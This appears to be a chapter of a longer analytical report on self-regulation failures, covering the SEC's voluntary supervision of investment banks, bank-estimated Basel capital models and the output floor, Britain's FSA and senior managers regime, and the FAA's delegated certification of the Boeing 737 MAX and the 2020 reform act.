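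The SEC ran the whole programme with about 25 people. It approved four of the five firms before it had finished inspecting them. Its rule required outside auditors to check each firm's risk controls, but the staff let the firms' internal auditors do it. In 2007 Cox moved responsibility for inspections from one SEC office to another, and each office then assumed the other would follow up on the earlier findings at Bear Stearns.

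The SEC division in charge rejected the report, complaining that Kyle had spent only three hours with its staff and that the inspectors had quoted informal notes out of context. It compared itself to an engineer who builds a ten-foot levee where the international standard calls for eight, and then meets a fifteen-foot flood. That is a fair defence of the capital and liquidity standards, but it does not explain why the staff watched the mortgage holdings grow without objecting. The inspector general did not claim that better supervision would have saved Bear Stearns, because the audit did not try to establish why the firm collapsed.

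### Cox's diagnosis

Cox ended the programme on 26 September 2008, the day after the inspector general signed the report. In an SEC statement, he said that voluntary regulation "does not work" and argued that the banks' freedom to leave had weakened the programme's perceived mandate.

By then he had no investment banks left to supervise. JPMorgan had bought Bear Stearns, Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve's supervision was compulsory, so the legal gap closed before Congress could act on it.

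Cox's account had changed over the year. In May he said that the programme had made "tremendous strides" in exposing hidden risks, and he blamed the failure on measurements that regulators used worldwide. He was already asking for a law making supervision of investment banks compulsory. By September he was also asking the Senate for power over credit default swaps, in *Testimony Concerning Turmoil in U.S. Credit Markets* (Cox, 2008). *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority* (2008), a post on the legal blog SEC Actions, discussed his requests alongside the inspector general's findings and predicted that Congress would want assurances about how the agency would use any new authority.

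Some evidence supports Cox's view. Kyle found no sign that the SEC had pressed Bear Stearns to raise more capital before March 2008. The staff acted as though they had no right to demand it while the bank's capital ratio stayed above 10 per cent, as officials might if they doubted their own authority.

But the freedom to leave gave banks less leverage than Cox suggested, because a bank that quit would have lost its more favorable capital treatment and faced the European restrictions again. The threat of withdrawal also does not explain why the SEC approved banks before it had finished inspecting them or why two offices lost track of the same findings. A compulsory regime with the same capital standards might not have done better. Cox himself listed Wachovia, Washington Mutual and IndyMac among the casualties, and supervision was compulsory for all three.

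Cox made a more useful admission in his October testimony, though it attracted less attention. He said that with hindsight he would have questioned every assumption behind the programme. In particular, he would have wanted his staff to challenge their reliance on capital standards designed for commercial banks, which, unlike investment banks, could borrow from the Federal Reserve in an emergency. New legal authority would not have corrected the mistake of relying on those standards.

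### Whether the 2004 rule let leverage soar

A popular account of the crisis is mostly wrong. It holds that the SEC abolished a cap on borrowing in 2004, usually given as 12 or 15 times capital, and that the banks then tripled their debts.

A 15-to-1 leverage limit applied to broker-dealers, but their parent companies had no explicit leverage limit before or after 2004. Broker-dealers could also choose a different test in place of the 15-to-1 limit, and GAO reports that most firms with customer accounts did. That test required capital of at least 2 per cent of what customers owed the firm.

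GAO also compared total assets with shareholders' equity at four of the five parent companies, all except Bear Stearns. A ratio of 25 means the firm owned $25 of assets for every dollar of its shareholders' money.

| Firm | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 34.5 | 18.7 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Lehman Brothers | 28.4 | 23.7 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
| Merrill Lynch | 30.9 | 17.2 | 21.6 | 31.9 |
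| Morgan Stanley | 22.5 | 24.2 | 31.7 | 33.4 |

Three of the four banks had more leverage in 1998, six years before the rule, than in 2006. But leverage rose at all four between 2003 and 2007, nearly doubling at Merrill Lynch. The models may have contributed a little to that rise. Officials at one of the banks told GAO that joining the voluntary program had reduced their broker-dealer's haircuts, though they attributed the firm's extra borrowing to market conditions. SEC staff said the broker-dealers generally did not use the lower haircuts to take larger positions.

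A fairer criticism is that the SEC gained some authority over the banks' parent companies in 2004 and did not use it to limit their borrowing. Bear Stearns had a leverage ratio of about 33 before it collapsed. The SEC had decided against a simple limit partly because such a limit would treat a government bond and a risky mortgage security as equally dangerous, and would encourage banks to move assets off their balance sheets. These drawbacks are real, but a simple limit would not have depended on each bank's opinion of its own assets, as the SEC's alternative did.

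### How a model sets a bank's capital

The idea of letting banks use their own risk models came from the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and regulators that writes international banking standards. Its Basel II rules, published in 2004, extended the use of these models from trading to ordinary lending. With its regulator's approval, a bank could estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year and put that number into a formula set by the committee.

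For a loan to a company, the formula is:

$$K = LGD \times \left[ N\!\left( \frac{N^{-1}(PD) + \sqrt{R}\,N^{-1}(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}} \right) - PD \right] \times MA$$

*K* is the capital required as a share of the loan, and *PD* is the bank's estimate of the probability of default. *LGD* is the share of the loan the bank would lose in a default. *R* measures how much borrowers tend to default together, *MA* is an adjustment for the length of the loan, and *N* is the cumulative normal distribution. The large fraction turns an average default probability into the default probability in a year so bad that it occurs once in a thousand. The formula then subtracts the average losses, because the bank should already have covered those through its interest rates and reserves.

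For example, a bank might lend €100 million to a borrower with a 1 per cent chance of default, and expect to lose 45 per cent of the money if the borrower defaults. The formula raises the probability of default to 14 per cent in the terrible year. Subtracting the original 1 per cent leaves 13 per cent, and 45 per cent of that is just under 5.9 per cent of the loan. Adjusting for a typical loan length of two and a half years raises this to 7.4 per cent, so the bank needs €7.4 million of capital.

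| Bank's estimate of default probability | Probability in a one-in-a-thousand year | Capital required for a €100 million loan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.8% | €5.6 million |
| 1% | 14.0% | €7.4 million |
| 2% | 19.0% | €9.2 million |

A bank that rates a borrower's chance of default at 1 per cent when it is really 2 per cent needs about a fifth less capital for the loan. Shareholders usually gain from this, because the same capital can support more loans.

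A regulator will struggle to detect the error. Suppose a bank has 500 such borrowers and expects five to default in a year, but ten do. The bank may have chosen an estimate that made its loans look safer, or it may have had a bad year. Because defaults come in clusters, the regulator can't easily tell which. A similar conflict of interest arises wherever a firm's own measurements determine how strictly a rule applies to it, as with the danger thresholds that AI developers set for themselves.

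### Evidence that banks shaded their estimates

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig tested this in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), using data on individual German loans. German banks began to use the Basel II models in 2007 but moved their loans over one portfolio at a time. For several years, the same bank had some loans whose capital charge depended on its own estimates and others whose charge the regulator fixed. The banks estimated default probabilities for both kinds, but a low estimate reduced the capital charge only for the first.

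Actual default rates exceeded the banks' predictions by 0.5 to 1 percentage points on loans whose capital requirements depended on those predictions. Loans with fixed capital charges did not show the same shortfall. The recession does not by itself explain this difference, because it hit both groups of loans. It could have explained a shortfall across all loans, since the financial crisis came soon after the models did and an unexpected recession would have made any honest forecast look too optimistic. The underestimates were also larger at banks that had more to gain from them.

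The study also examined interest rates. Banks charged more for the loans under the models, even though they reported them as less risky. Loan officers who believed the reported numbers would have had no reason to charge a higher rate. This is the best evidence in the study that banks knew the risks and understated them, since a default rate alone can't distinguish a biased estimate from a mistaken one.

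Matthew Plosser and João Santos found a similar pattern in the United States, in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2018). Several banks often share a large corporate loan, and each separately estimates the borrower's chance of default, so any difference between the estimates must come from the banks. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk, and across a portfolio the gap in estimated default probability could reach one percentage point. The low-capital banks' estimates were also less closely related to the interest rates on the loans.

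That study can't show which bank was right about a given borrower, and a bank might be short of capital because it is optimistic about everything. But Plosser and Santos found that the same bank's estimates changed with its capital over time, which permanent optimism would not explain. Together, the two studies are good evidence that incentives influenced the estimates, and they suggest that regulators' approval of the models did not prevent this.

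These findings differ from the evidence about bank chief executives, many of whom lost fortunes on their own banks' shares and seem to have misjudged the danger honestly. A bank can be wrong about a housing crash and also deliberately understate risk in the estimates it sends to its regulator. The understatement is easier to address, because a regulator can limit how much a bank gains from a low estimate.

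### A floor under the models

The Basel Committee took that approach in December 2017, as part of the Basel III reforms. It kept internal models but added an *output floor*. A bank must also calculate its risk-weighted assets with the regulator's standard weights, and the total from its own models may not fall below 72.5 per cent of that figure.

Suppose the standard weights give a bank €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and its own models give €60 billion. The floor requires the bank to use €72.5 billion. Once a bank reaches the floor, understating risk further doesn't reduce the capital it must hold, but a bank above the floor still has an incentive to understate risk.

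Banks objected that a floor penalises those with safe loans. A lender with unusually safe mortgages has to hold capital as though they were closer to average, and may move into riskier lending that earns more for the same capital. This objection, a version of the SEC's argument against a leverage limit, is correct but incomplete. The floor makes capital requirements less sensitive to risk, but also less dependent on the bank's own estimate of that risk. The German results suggest that this is a reasonable trade-off, because much of the apparent sensitivity to risk did not reflect actual risk.

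Governments have been slow to introduce the floor. The committee planned for it to start in 2022 and reach its full level in 2027, but postponed both dates by a year during the pandemic. The European Union started in January 2025 at 50 per cent. Its floor is 55 per cent in 2026 and should reach 72.5 per cent in 2030, though concessions for some mortgages and company loans will last longer. Britain put off its start until January 2027. Canada had raised its floor to 67.5 per cent by February 2025, when its regulator halted further increases until it knew what other countries would do.

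The United States has a stricter rule under an earlier law, the Dodd-Frank Act, which makes the largest banks calculate their capital requirements with both models and standard weights and meet the higher of the two. In 2023 American regulators proposed to go further and largely remove internal models from the calculation for loans. Banks campaigned hard against the plan, and in 2024 the Federal Reserve announced a much weaker version. The regulators had adopted neither by the start of 2026.

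### Britain's reliance on senior managers

Britain offers a test of Cox's diagnosis, because its regulator had the legal authority he said the SEC lacked. From 2001, supervision by the Financial Services Authority (FSA) was mandatory for every British bank, but the FSA still left many of the important judgements to the banks.

The FSA had a long rulebook, but it preferred to rely on 11 broad principles. One required firms to take reasonable care to organise their affairs responsibly, with adequate systems for managing risk. Senior managers decided what this meant for their own business. Principles cover products that don't exist yet, and they avoid the problems of detailed rules, which go out of date and invite firms to look for gaps. But this approach works only if managers apply the principles even when doing so costs money, or if supervisors overrule them when they don't.

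Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, funded itself largely by borrowing in financial markets, which made it vulnerable if those markets closed. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *The Run on the Rock* (2008) describes how the FSA approved the bank's internal models at the end of June 2007. Using them reduced the capital it had to hold, and in July it announced a 30 per cent increase in its dividend. In September its depositors queued in the streets to withdraw their savings. The models covered mortgage defaults, and the FSA had examined that risk closely enough to let the bank hold less capital. But the bank was brought down by its dependence on market funding, a larger risk that was already plainly visible.

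Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said in a March 2009 speech, *Delivering Intensive Supervision and Credible Deterrence*, that the FSA had checked whether firms had suitable systems and then trusted managers to make the right decisions. The FSA had not thought it was a regulator's job to question a bank's strategy. Sants said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". He promised that supervisors would now challenge managers' judgements before they went wrong.

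The line about principles is misleading, because Northern Rock's managers could choose a dangerous way of funding the bank without being dishonest. His account of how the FSA had supervised is the more serious admission. He had helped to run that supervision, first as head of the FSA's wholesale markets division and then as chief executive.

*The Turner Review* (2009), by Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, said the FSA had assumed that markets usually correct themselves and that a bank's senior managers and board are better placed than a regulator to judge its risks. Turner rejected both assumptions as a basis for supervision. He also criticised value at risk, because models built on short runs of recent data show low risk after a few calm years, which is when banks have often taken on the most. He called for banks to hold much more capital against their trading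 and for a simple leverage limit as a backstop to the models. Basel III later adopted such a limit.

Turner told Parliament that politicians had pressed the FSA to be less intrusive. Gordon Brown, who had designed the FSA as chancellor and was prime minister by the time of the crisis, conceded something similar in an ITV interview in April 2010. He said banks had come to him in the 1990s asking for less regulation, when in fact "we should have been regulating them more". He said he had learned not to accept an industry's word about what was good for it. This was during an election campaign, when admitting a mistake was politically damaging but might also weaken his opponents' attacks. At a conference in 2011 he gave a more technical account, saying the mistake had been to look for trouble in individual banks and overlook the connections between them. In 2010 he had put more of the blame on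 listening to the industry.

Parliament abolished the FSA in 2013 and divided its work between the Bank of England and a new conduct regulator. It kept the principle that managers are responsible for a bank's risks, but tried to make that responsibility enforceable. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that executives escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The FSA fined only one executive, Peter Cummings, after the failure of HBOS, one of Britain's largest banks.

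The senior managers regime, which began in March 2016, requires a bank to give each top executive a written statement of their responsibilities. Regulators approve each appointment in advance. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the executive in charge of that area for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A separate criminal offence covers reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail.

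The law was tougher when Parliament first passed it, because executives would have had to prove that they took reasonable steps. The government reversed this before the regime began, so regulators now have to prove that an executive did not. They have brought few prominent cases. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify a whistleblower, and in 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, a former technology chief at TSB, over a failed computer migration.

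The small number of penalties could mean that the regime deters misconduct or that it is hard to enforce. In a 2020 survey by the Bank of England's supervisors, about 95 per cent of firms said the regime had improved individual behaviour, but the regulator was again relying on firms to assess themselves. The regime should work best against neglect, where a named person failed to do an identifiable job. It offers less protection against the kind of error that ruined many banks in 2008, because an executive who followed the same models as everyone else can plausibly claim to have taken reasonable steps.

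In July 2025 the British government proposed loosening the regime by requiring advance approval for fewer appointments, and set a target of halving the burden on firms. It said this would help make the City of London more competitive, which was also an argument for the FSA's light approach before the crisis.

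## Letting the manufacturer certify its own design: the Boeing 737 MAX

A bank that used its own risk model had to report the results to a supervisor, who could in principle reject them. Boeing needed less outside approval because the FAA had authorised some of the company's employees to accept its work on the agency's behalf. By the time the FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, these employees were responsible for most of the plans for showing that the plane was safe.

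### How the FAA approves a design

Airlines may not fly a new type of aircraft until the FAA has issued a type certificate, its approval of the design. The manufacturer must show that the aircraft meets the safety rules, and the FAA must find that it does. The agency first decides which rules apply. It then agrees with the manufacturer on certification plans, each describing the tests and analyses that will show compliance for part of the aircraft. Once engineers have done that work and someone has checked it, the FAA decides whether to issue the certificate. This took five years for the MAX. It usually takes five to eight, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), from a panel that the Transportation Department set up after the crashes.

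The FAA delegates testing and analysis. Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator in 2019, told senators on 17 June 2020 that the agency keeps the final decision for itself. The official transcript is the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 116-588*.

The FAA has used private engineers for decades. Under the older system, it appointed individual engineers at a manufacturer, who dealt with the agency directly. Since 2005, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) has let the FAA authorise a whole unit within the company. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, overseen by an FAA office of roughly 45 people. Boeing employed and chose the members. Dickson said the FAA approved their qualifications and backgrounds but did not select them individually.

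An engineer in the unit might therefore represent the FAA in judging her colleagues' analysis while the manager who decided her pay was waiting for the aircraft. ODA rules forbid the company to interfere with her judgement, but she might not recognise a deadline as interference, or want to report her own manager for it.

The FAA decides plan by plan what to keep. It normally holds on to whatever is new or complicated and hands over more as test results come in and its confidence grows. The Department of Transportation OIG (2020), the department's Office of Inspector General, traced this in a timeline of the MAX's certification. At the start the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 plans, or 32 per cent. By November 2016, four months before it issued the certificate, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 per cent. (The special committee counted 35 of 93 plans as open to delegation at the start.)

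The 87 per cent figure is less damning than it sounds, because delegation is supposed to rise as a project matures. Delegation becomes dangerous if the manufacturer changes something important after the FAA has stopped looking at it closely.

The rules also required less scrutiny of the MAX than of a new aircraft. The FAA had first certified the 737 in 1967, and Boeing applied to amend that certificate, so the agency had to examine only what had changed and what the changes affected. Boeing's early description of the aircraft determined whether it qualified for this treatment and guided the FAA's choice of which plans to keep under its own review. If the description was incomplete, the FAA could examine the aircraft less closely and miss the omission.

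### How MCAS got through

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some steep manoeuvres they tended to lift the nose. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose rose too far, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose back down. To detect the rise, it used an angle-of-attack sensor, a vane on the fuselage that measures the angle of the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

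Boeing told the FAA about MCAS in meetings in 2012 and 2013 but did not emphasise it, according to Insurance Journal's report on the inspector general's timeline. The company had a reason to be quiet, because it had promised airlines that 737 pilots could move to the MAX without simulator training, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if they did need it. In a 2013 internal memo, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean more certification work and training. They proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, an older feature of the 737. Delegation failed here because a Boeing engineer authorised to represent the FAA agreed to this plan to attract less of the FAA's attention.

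#### The hazard rating

Engineers must rate how bad each possible failure would be, and the rating determines how rare the failure has to be.

| Rating | Effect of the failure | Roughly how often it may happen |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Smaller safety margins, more work for the crew | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, perhaps a few deaths | Once in 10 million flight hours |
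| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Once in a billion flight hours |

Suppose a sensor gives a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 hours. (The figure is invented.) One such sensor is good enough for a system whose failure would be major, but it misses the catastrophic standard by a factor of 10,000. Two sensors that must agree would meet that standard easily, because the chance of both failing in the same hour is

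$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = \frac{1}{10 \text{ billion}}$$

as long as nothing causes them to fail together.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in ordinary flight as a "major" hazard, so a single sensor was acceptable. Boeing based this rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the fault as a runaway stabiliser, for which they already had a checklist, and begin to correct it within about four seconds. FAA guidance allowed this kind of assumption.

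Boeing had evidence against its assumption that pilots would respond quickly. In 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the outcome catastrophic. House investigators found that Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the result and did not pass it on. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, later found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to a moving stabiliser without simulating the failed sensor. A failed sensor also sets off several other alarms, so the test pilots faced a much easier problem than the pilots in the crashes.

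#### The redesign of 2016

MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and it acted only at high speed, when it detected both a high angle of attack and unusually strong g-forces. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled poorly at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to cover this, raised its limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition, which a slow aircraft would not meet. One wrong sensor could now trigger a movement four times as large. MCAS could also act again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it, and the stabiliser could travel only about five degrees nose-down in total.

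The FAA should have reopened its safety assessment after a change this large. According to Courthouse News, Boeing did not submit documents about the change to the agency's certification engineers, although FAA staff who took part in flight testing knew about it. The inspector general found that Boeing did not report the scope of the changes or their possible effect on safety, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). Gates (2021) explains in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* that the FAA relied on manufacturers to flag significant changes.

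The check on the redesign failed because Boeing didn't send the information and the FAA employees who had it didn't pass it to the colleagues who needed it.

Boeing and the FAA each carried out certification flights with MCAS installed, but these could not make up for the missing analysis, because a flight with working sensors does not show what MCAS does when a sensor fails. The special committee noted that the rules did not require anyone to test a mechanical failure combined with a human one.

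Pilots were the last safeguard, and most of them did not know MCAS existed. In March 2016, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to leave it out of the pilots' manual. The FAA group that sets training requirements agreed, without knowing that Boeing had expanded MCAS to act at low speed. That November, after seeing it do so in a simulator, Forkner wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly "basically lied to the regulators." Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022.

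Brazil's regulator did better at informing pilots. When it examined the MAX in 2017, it listed MCAS among the changes they had to know about, as Senator Jacky Rosen reminded Dickson. Dickson agreed that American pilots should have had the information too. But Brazil also approved the aircraft, and listing MCAS as a training item doesn't show that the regulator noticed the system depended on one sensor.

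### The months between the crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Bali to Jakarta with a faulty replacement sensor, and MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit as a passenger, worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the captain then reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention cutting power to the stabiliser. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS forced the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

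The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November reminding pilots of the runaway stabiliser checklist, but the directive did not name MCAS. In early December, agency staff estimated that if Boeing left the software unchanged, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, which they assumed to be some 4,800 aircraft flying for several decades. The FAA did not publish the estimate, and it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

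Senator Edward Markey told Dickson that the agency had known the aircraft was unsafe and had gambled with thousands of lives. Dickson replied that the document was an actuarial calculation to support decisions and did not predict anything. That distinction is thin, but the calculation explains the decision. Fewer than 400 MAXs were in service, less than a tenth of the fleet the calculation assumed, and Boeing expected to have a correction within months. A rough estimate based on the FAA's figures puts the chance of another crash in the following three months at about 1 per cent. An official could therefore see the forecast of 15 crashes and still conclude that there was time to make the correction.

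The mistake was the earlier assumption that 99 crews out of 100 would handle the failure correctly. By then the failure had occurred on two flights, and one of them had crashed. Two flights are too few to establish a rate, but if only one crew in 100 mishandled the failure, the chance of losing at least one of the two aircraft would have been about 2 per cent. The FAA could answer that its directive had since told pilots what to do. But it was still relying on the belief about pilots that had produced the hazard rating, and it had new evidence against that belief.

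On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. The pilots cut power to the stabiliser, as the directive instructed, but could not move it back by hand at the speed they were flying. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had done so.

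### Pressure on Boeing's engineers

House investigators also obtained an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, when the MAX was close to certification. Of the more than 500 employees involved in certification who responded, 39 per cent perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The survey covered Boeing's other airliners as well as the MAX, and it did not link the pressure to any particular approval. Employees with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, and "potential" undue pressure could include an ordinary argument about a deadline. But these limitations do not easily explain why 29 per cent of respondents saw a risk in reporting company pressure to the FAA. Delegation relies on engineers to make those reports, so the complaints that reached the agency would have understated the problem.

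Senator Amy Klobuchar raised the survey with Dickson, along with an inspector general's finding that the FAA had overseen only 4 per cent of the company employees doing certification work. Dickson said the agency was investigating cases of undue pressure. He proposed a compulsory safety management system, which would make it easier for employees to raise concerns and make the manufacturer's most senior managers responsible.

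### What the investigators concluded

The FAA commissioned the earliest of the large inquiries, the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Christopher Hart, a former head of the National Transportation Safety Board, chaired a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. According to Senator Deb Fischer's summary of the review's October 2019 report, the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that did not talk to one another, so nobody could easily see what the system had become. The review also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's authorised engineers.

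The Department of Transportation OIG reached a similar view in its full audit of February 2021. It found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that FAA guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old aircraft models. The audit also criticised delegation, finding that Boeing's ODA structure did not give its members enough independence. FAA engineers in the Boeing office struggled to do their own certification work while overseeing Boeing's. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations.

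The same audit found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. House Republicans and Democrats drew opposite lessons from this. When the inspector general's timeline appeared, the senior Republicans on aviation said in a statement carried by AJOT, a transport trade publication, that it showed officials had followed the process but relied on assumptions they now had to re-examine. The House committee's September 2020 report, written by Democratic staff, argued that the rules themselves were at fault if an aircraft model could comply with them and still crash twice in five months.

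The Democrats have the stronger argument, though "followed the process" is a little generous to everyone. A process that relies on the manufacturer to disclose major changes has not really worked if the manufacturer doesn't disclose them.

The House report went further than the others and accused the FAA of regulatory capture. It drew on about two dozen interviews and some 600,000 pages of records. Its best evidence for capture concerns parts of the aircraft other than MCAS. FAA specialists had wanted Boeing to protect the MAX's rudder cables against debris from a disintegrating engine, but agency managers accepted Boeing's view that this was impractical. The specialists understood the risk and their own superiors overruled them, so missing information wasn't the problem. That dispute doesn't show that capture explains MCAS, because the specialists never got far enough with MCAS to object.

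### What Dickson conceded

The FAA took more than a year after the second crash to admit fault. At a Senate hearing in July 2019, an agency witness called the process for certifying the MAX fundamentally sound (O'Connor, *Senate Subcommittee Grills FAA On MAX Oversight*). That December, FAA chief Dickson told the House that the certification system "is not broken" (Kerley, Kaji and Vann, 2019, *FAA chief tells lawmakers aircraft certification system 'is not broken'*).

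Dickson's prepared statement for the Senate in June 2020, *Examining the Federal Aviation Administration's Oversight of Aircraft Certification* (Dickson, 2020), contained no admission either. In it, he promised improvements and said that the FAA was delegating nothing to Boeing as it decided whether the MAX could fly again. He conceded fault only when Senator Ted Cruz questioned him. Asked whether the agency had failed in certifying the MAX, Dickson said that there were mistakes made. Cruz told him to stop using the passive voice and say who had made them. Dickson answered that the manufacturer had, and that "the FAA made mistakes in its oversight of the manufacturer".

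Cruz then asked what the mistakes were. Dickson again used the passive voice, saying that the system's full implications "were not understood" while its design was changing. He confirmed that the FAA had not fired or disciplined anyone over the matter.

Dickson was not at the FAA when it certified the MAX, so the admission was less damaging to him than it would have been to his predecessors. The admission was also narrow. When Senator Richard Blumenthal suggested that the FAA had handed over authority for the flight controls, Dickson said this had not happened until "very late in the project". Blumenthal replied that late is often the critical phase. He was right about MCAS, because Boeing made its most dangerous change to the system with about a year left in the project.

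Dickson described delegation as a "trust but verify" system in which a company has to earn the FAA's trust. He told Cruz that Boeing's fragmented information had damaged that trust. But to verify an account, the FAA needs a way to learn what the account leaves out, and Dickson did not identify one that the agency had used.

He also doubted that the FAA would make flying safer by choosing the ODA engineers itself, as a Senate bill then proposed. Congress gave the agency a say over individual appointments in a reform law that December. He thought the FAA had overseen the system badly but that the system was worth keeping. His successor's admission in 2024, about Boeing's factories, was similar.

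### The case for delegation

The special committee had already made that argument, more confidently, in January 2020. It called delegation "appropriate and effective" and warned that dismantling it could make flying less safe. It said the FAA had followed its rules in certifying the MAX and had chosen sensibly which parts of the work to keep for itself. The committee asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether Boeing would have produced a safer aircraft if it had applied for an entirely new certificate, and the experts all said no.

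Its members knew the industry, and some of their case is strong. The FAA could not do all this work itself without hiring many more engineers. Over five years, its certification staff had issued more than 1,100 documents setting out the terms of type certificates and over 4,000 approvals for modifications, while also overseeing American-designed aircraft already in service. If they had to check routine calculations as well, they would have less time for the unfamiliar systems that most need independent review.

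The committee's safety statistics are weaker evidence for delegation than they appear. It reported that deaths on American airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 financial year to 0.6 in 2019. But 1996 was an unusually deadly year, and the 2019 figure leaves out both MAX crashes because the airlines were foreign. Delegation was in use in some form throughout the period, but training and cockpit warnings also improved, and more safety data was shared. The figures therefore show that flying can become very safe under delegation, but not how much delegation contributed.

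The special committee was open about its limits as an investigator. Its approach was "collaborative, not investigatory", and it aimed to improve the process without assigning blame. One of its leaders told reporters that examining Boeing's internal emails, some of which mentioned hiding problems from regulators, was outside its charter, according to an article reposted by MarketBeat (2020). The committee described MCAS as an extension of the speed trim system, as Boeing employees had planned to do in 2013. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees the FAA, wrote the next day that the report fell short (*Cantwell to Chao*, 2020). Even so, the special committee was concerned enough about pressure on ODA engineers to recommend that the FAA and industry address it.

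Its most useful finding for defending delegation is that the FAA kept the approval of the flight controls, including MCAS, for several years before delegating it. Government engineers were responsible for approving the system during that time and did not stop it. They might well have missed the fault even if they had never delegated anything, because they would have started from Boeing's description and probably from the same four-second assumption, which their own guidance allowed. FAA flight-test staff knew about the redesign and did not alert the certification engineers, and no rule about delegation would have made them do so. Forkner dealt with the FAA's own training specialists rather than with Boeing's authorised engineers, so taking work back from the ODA unit would not have exposed him.

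The FAA relied more fundamentally on Boeing's account of its own aircraft, and would have done so under any division of the work. Delegation was therefore not the only cause of the failure, and perhaps not the main one, but it made this reliance worse in two ways. First, Boeing employees with a duty to the FAA knew about the 2012 simulator result and the plan to play down MCAS. An FAA engineer who knew the same things would not have had a competing loyalty to Boeing as an employer. Second, an agency that hands over most of the detailed work gives its own engineers less practice at it, so they are less likely to notice when an explanation is incomplete.

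The MAX's return to service gives some idea of what the FAA could do when it delegated no part of the review to Boeing. The review after the grounding lasted 20 months and led to changes well beyond MCAS. The aircraft's two flight control computers now check each other's signals, a much more ambitious redesign than the original problem seemed to require. This suggests that FAA engineers could have found serious weaknesses earlier if they had looked as hard. But they were reviewing a single aircraft, after 346 deaths and under worldwide scrutiny, and the FAA could not give every new model that much attention.

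A separate Senate Commerce Committee investigation, based largely on whistleblowers, found that Boeing improperly influenced FAA simulator tests during the same review, even though the FAA had ended delegation and was running the tests itself. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, and the assumption about those reactions had failed in both crashes.

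## Aviation reform and the FAA's second admission

In December 2020, a month after the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again, Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020). The Act kept delegation despite the two MAX crashes. It left Boeing's authorised engineers in place and tried to close the gaps that investigators had found in the delegation system.

### What the 2020 Act changed

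Most of the main provisions answer a particular failure in the certification of the MAX.

| What went wrong | What the Act required |
|---|---|
| Boeing chose the employees who acted for the FAA | From January 2022 the FAA must approve each new member of a unit that does design work, and may withdraw its approval at any time |
| The FAA accepted an assumption that pilots would react to an MCAS fault within about four seconds | The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about human behaviour |
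| Boeing did not tell the FAA's certification engineers about the 2016 redesign | Manufacturers must disclose any system that can alter the flight path without a pilot's command, how it can fail, and any later change that matters |
| Information reached separate FAA groups in fragments | An applicant changing an existing model must list all known changes in one document at the start, and a team of specialists advises the FAA on new technology |
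| The pilots' manual left out MCAS | Manuals must describe such systems and tell pilots what to do if they fail |
| Boeing's authorised engineers feared the consequences of reporting pressure | A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with their work breaks the law |
| FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists | Disputes go through a formal appeal, and senior officials must disclose private contacts with the company while it lasts |

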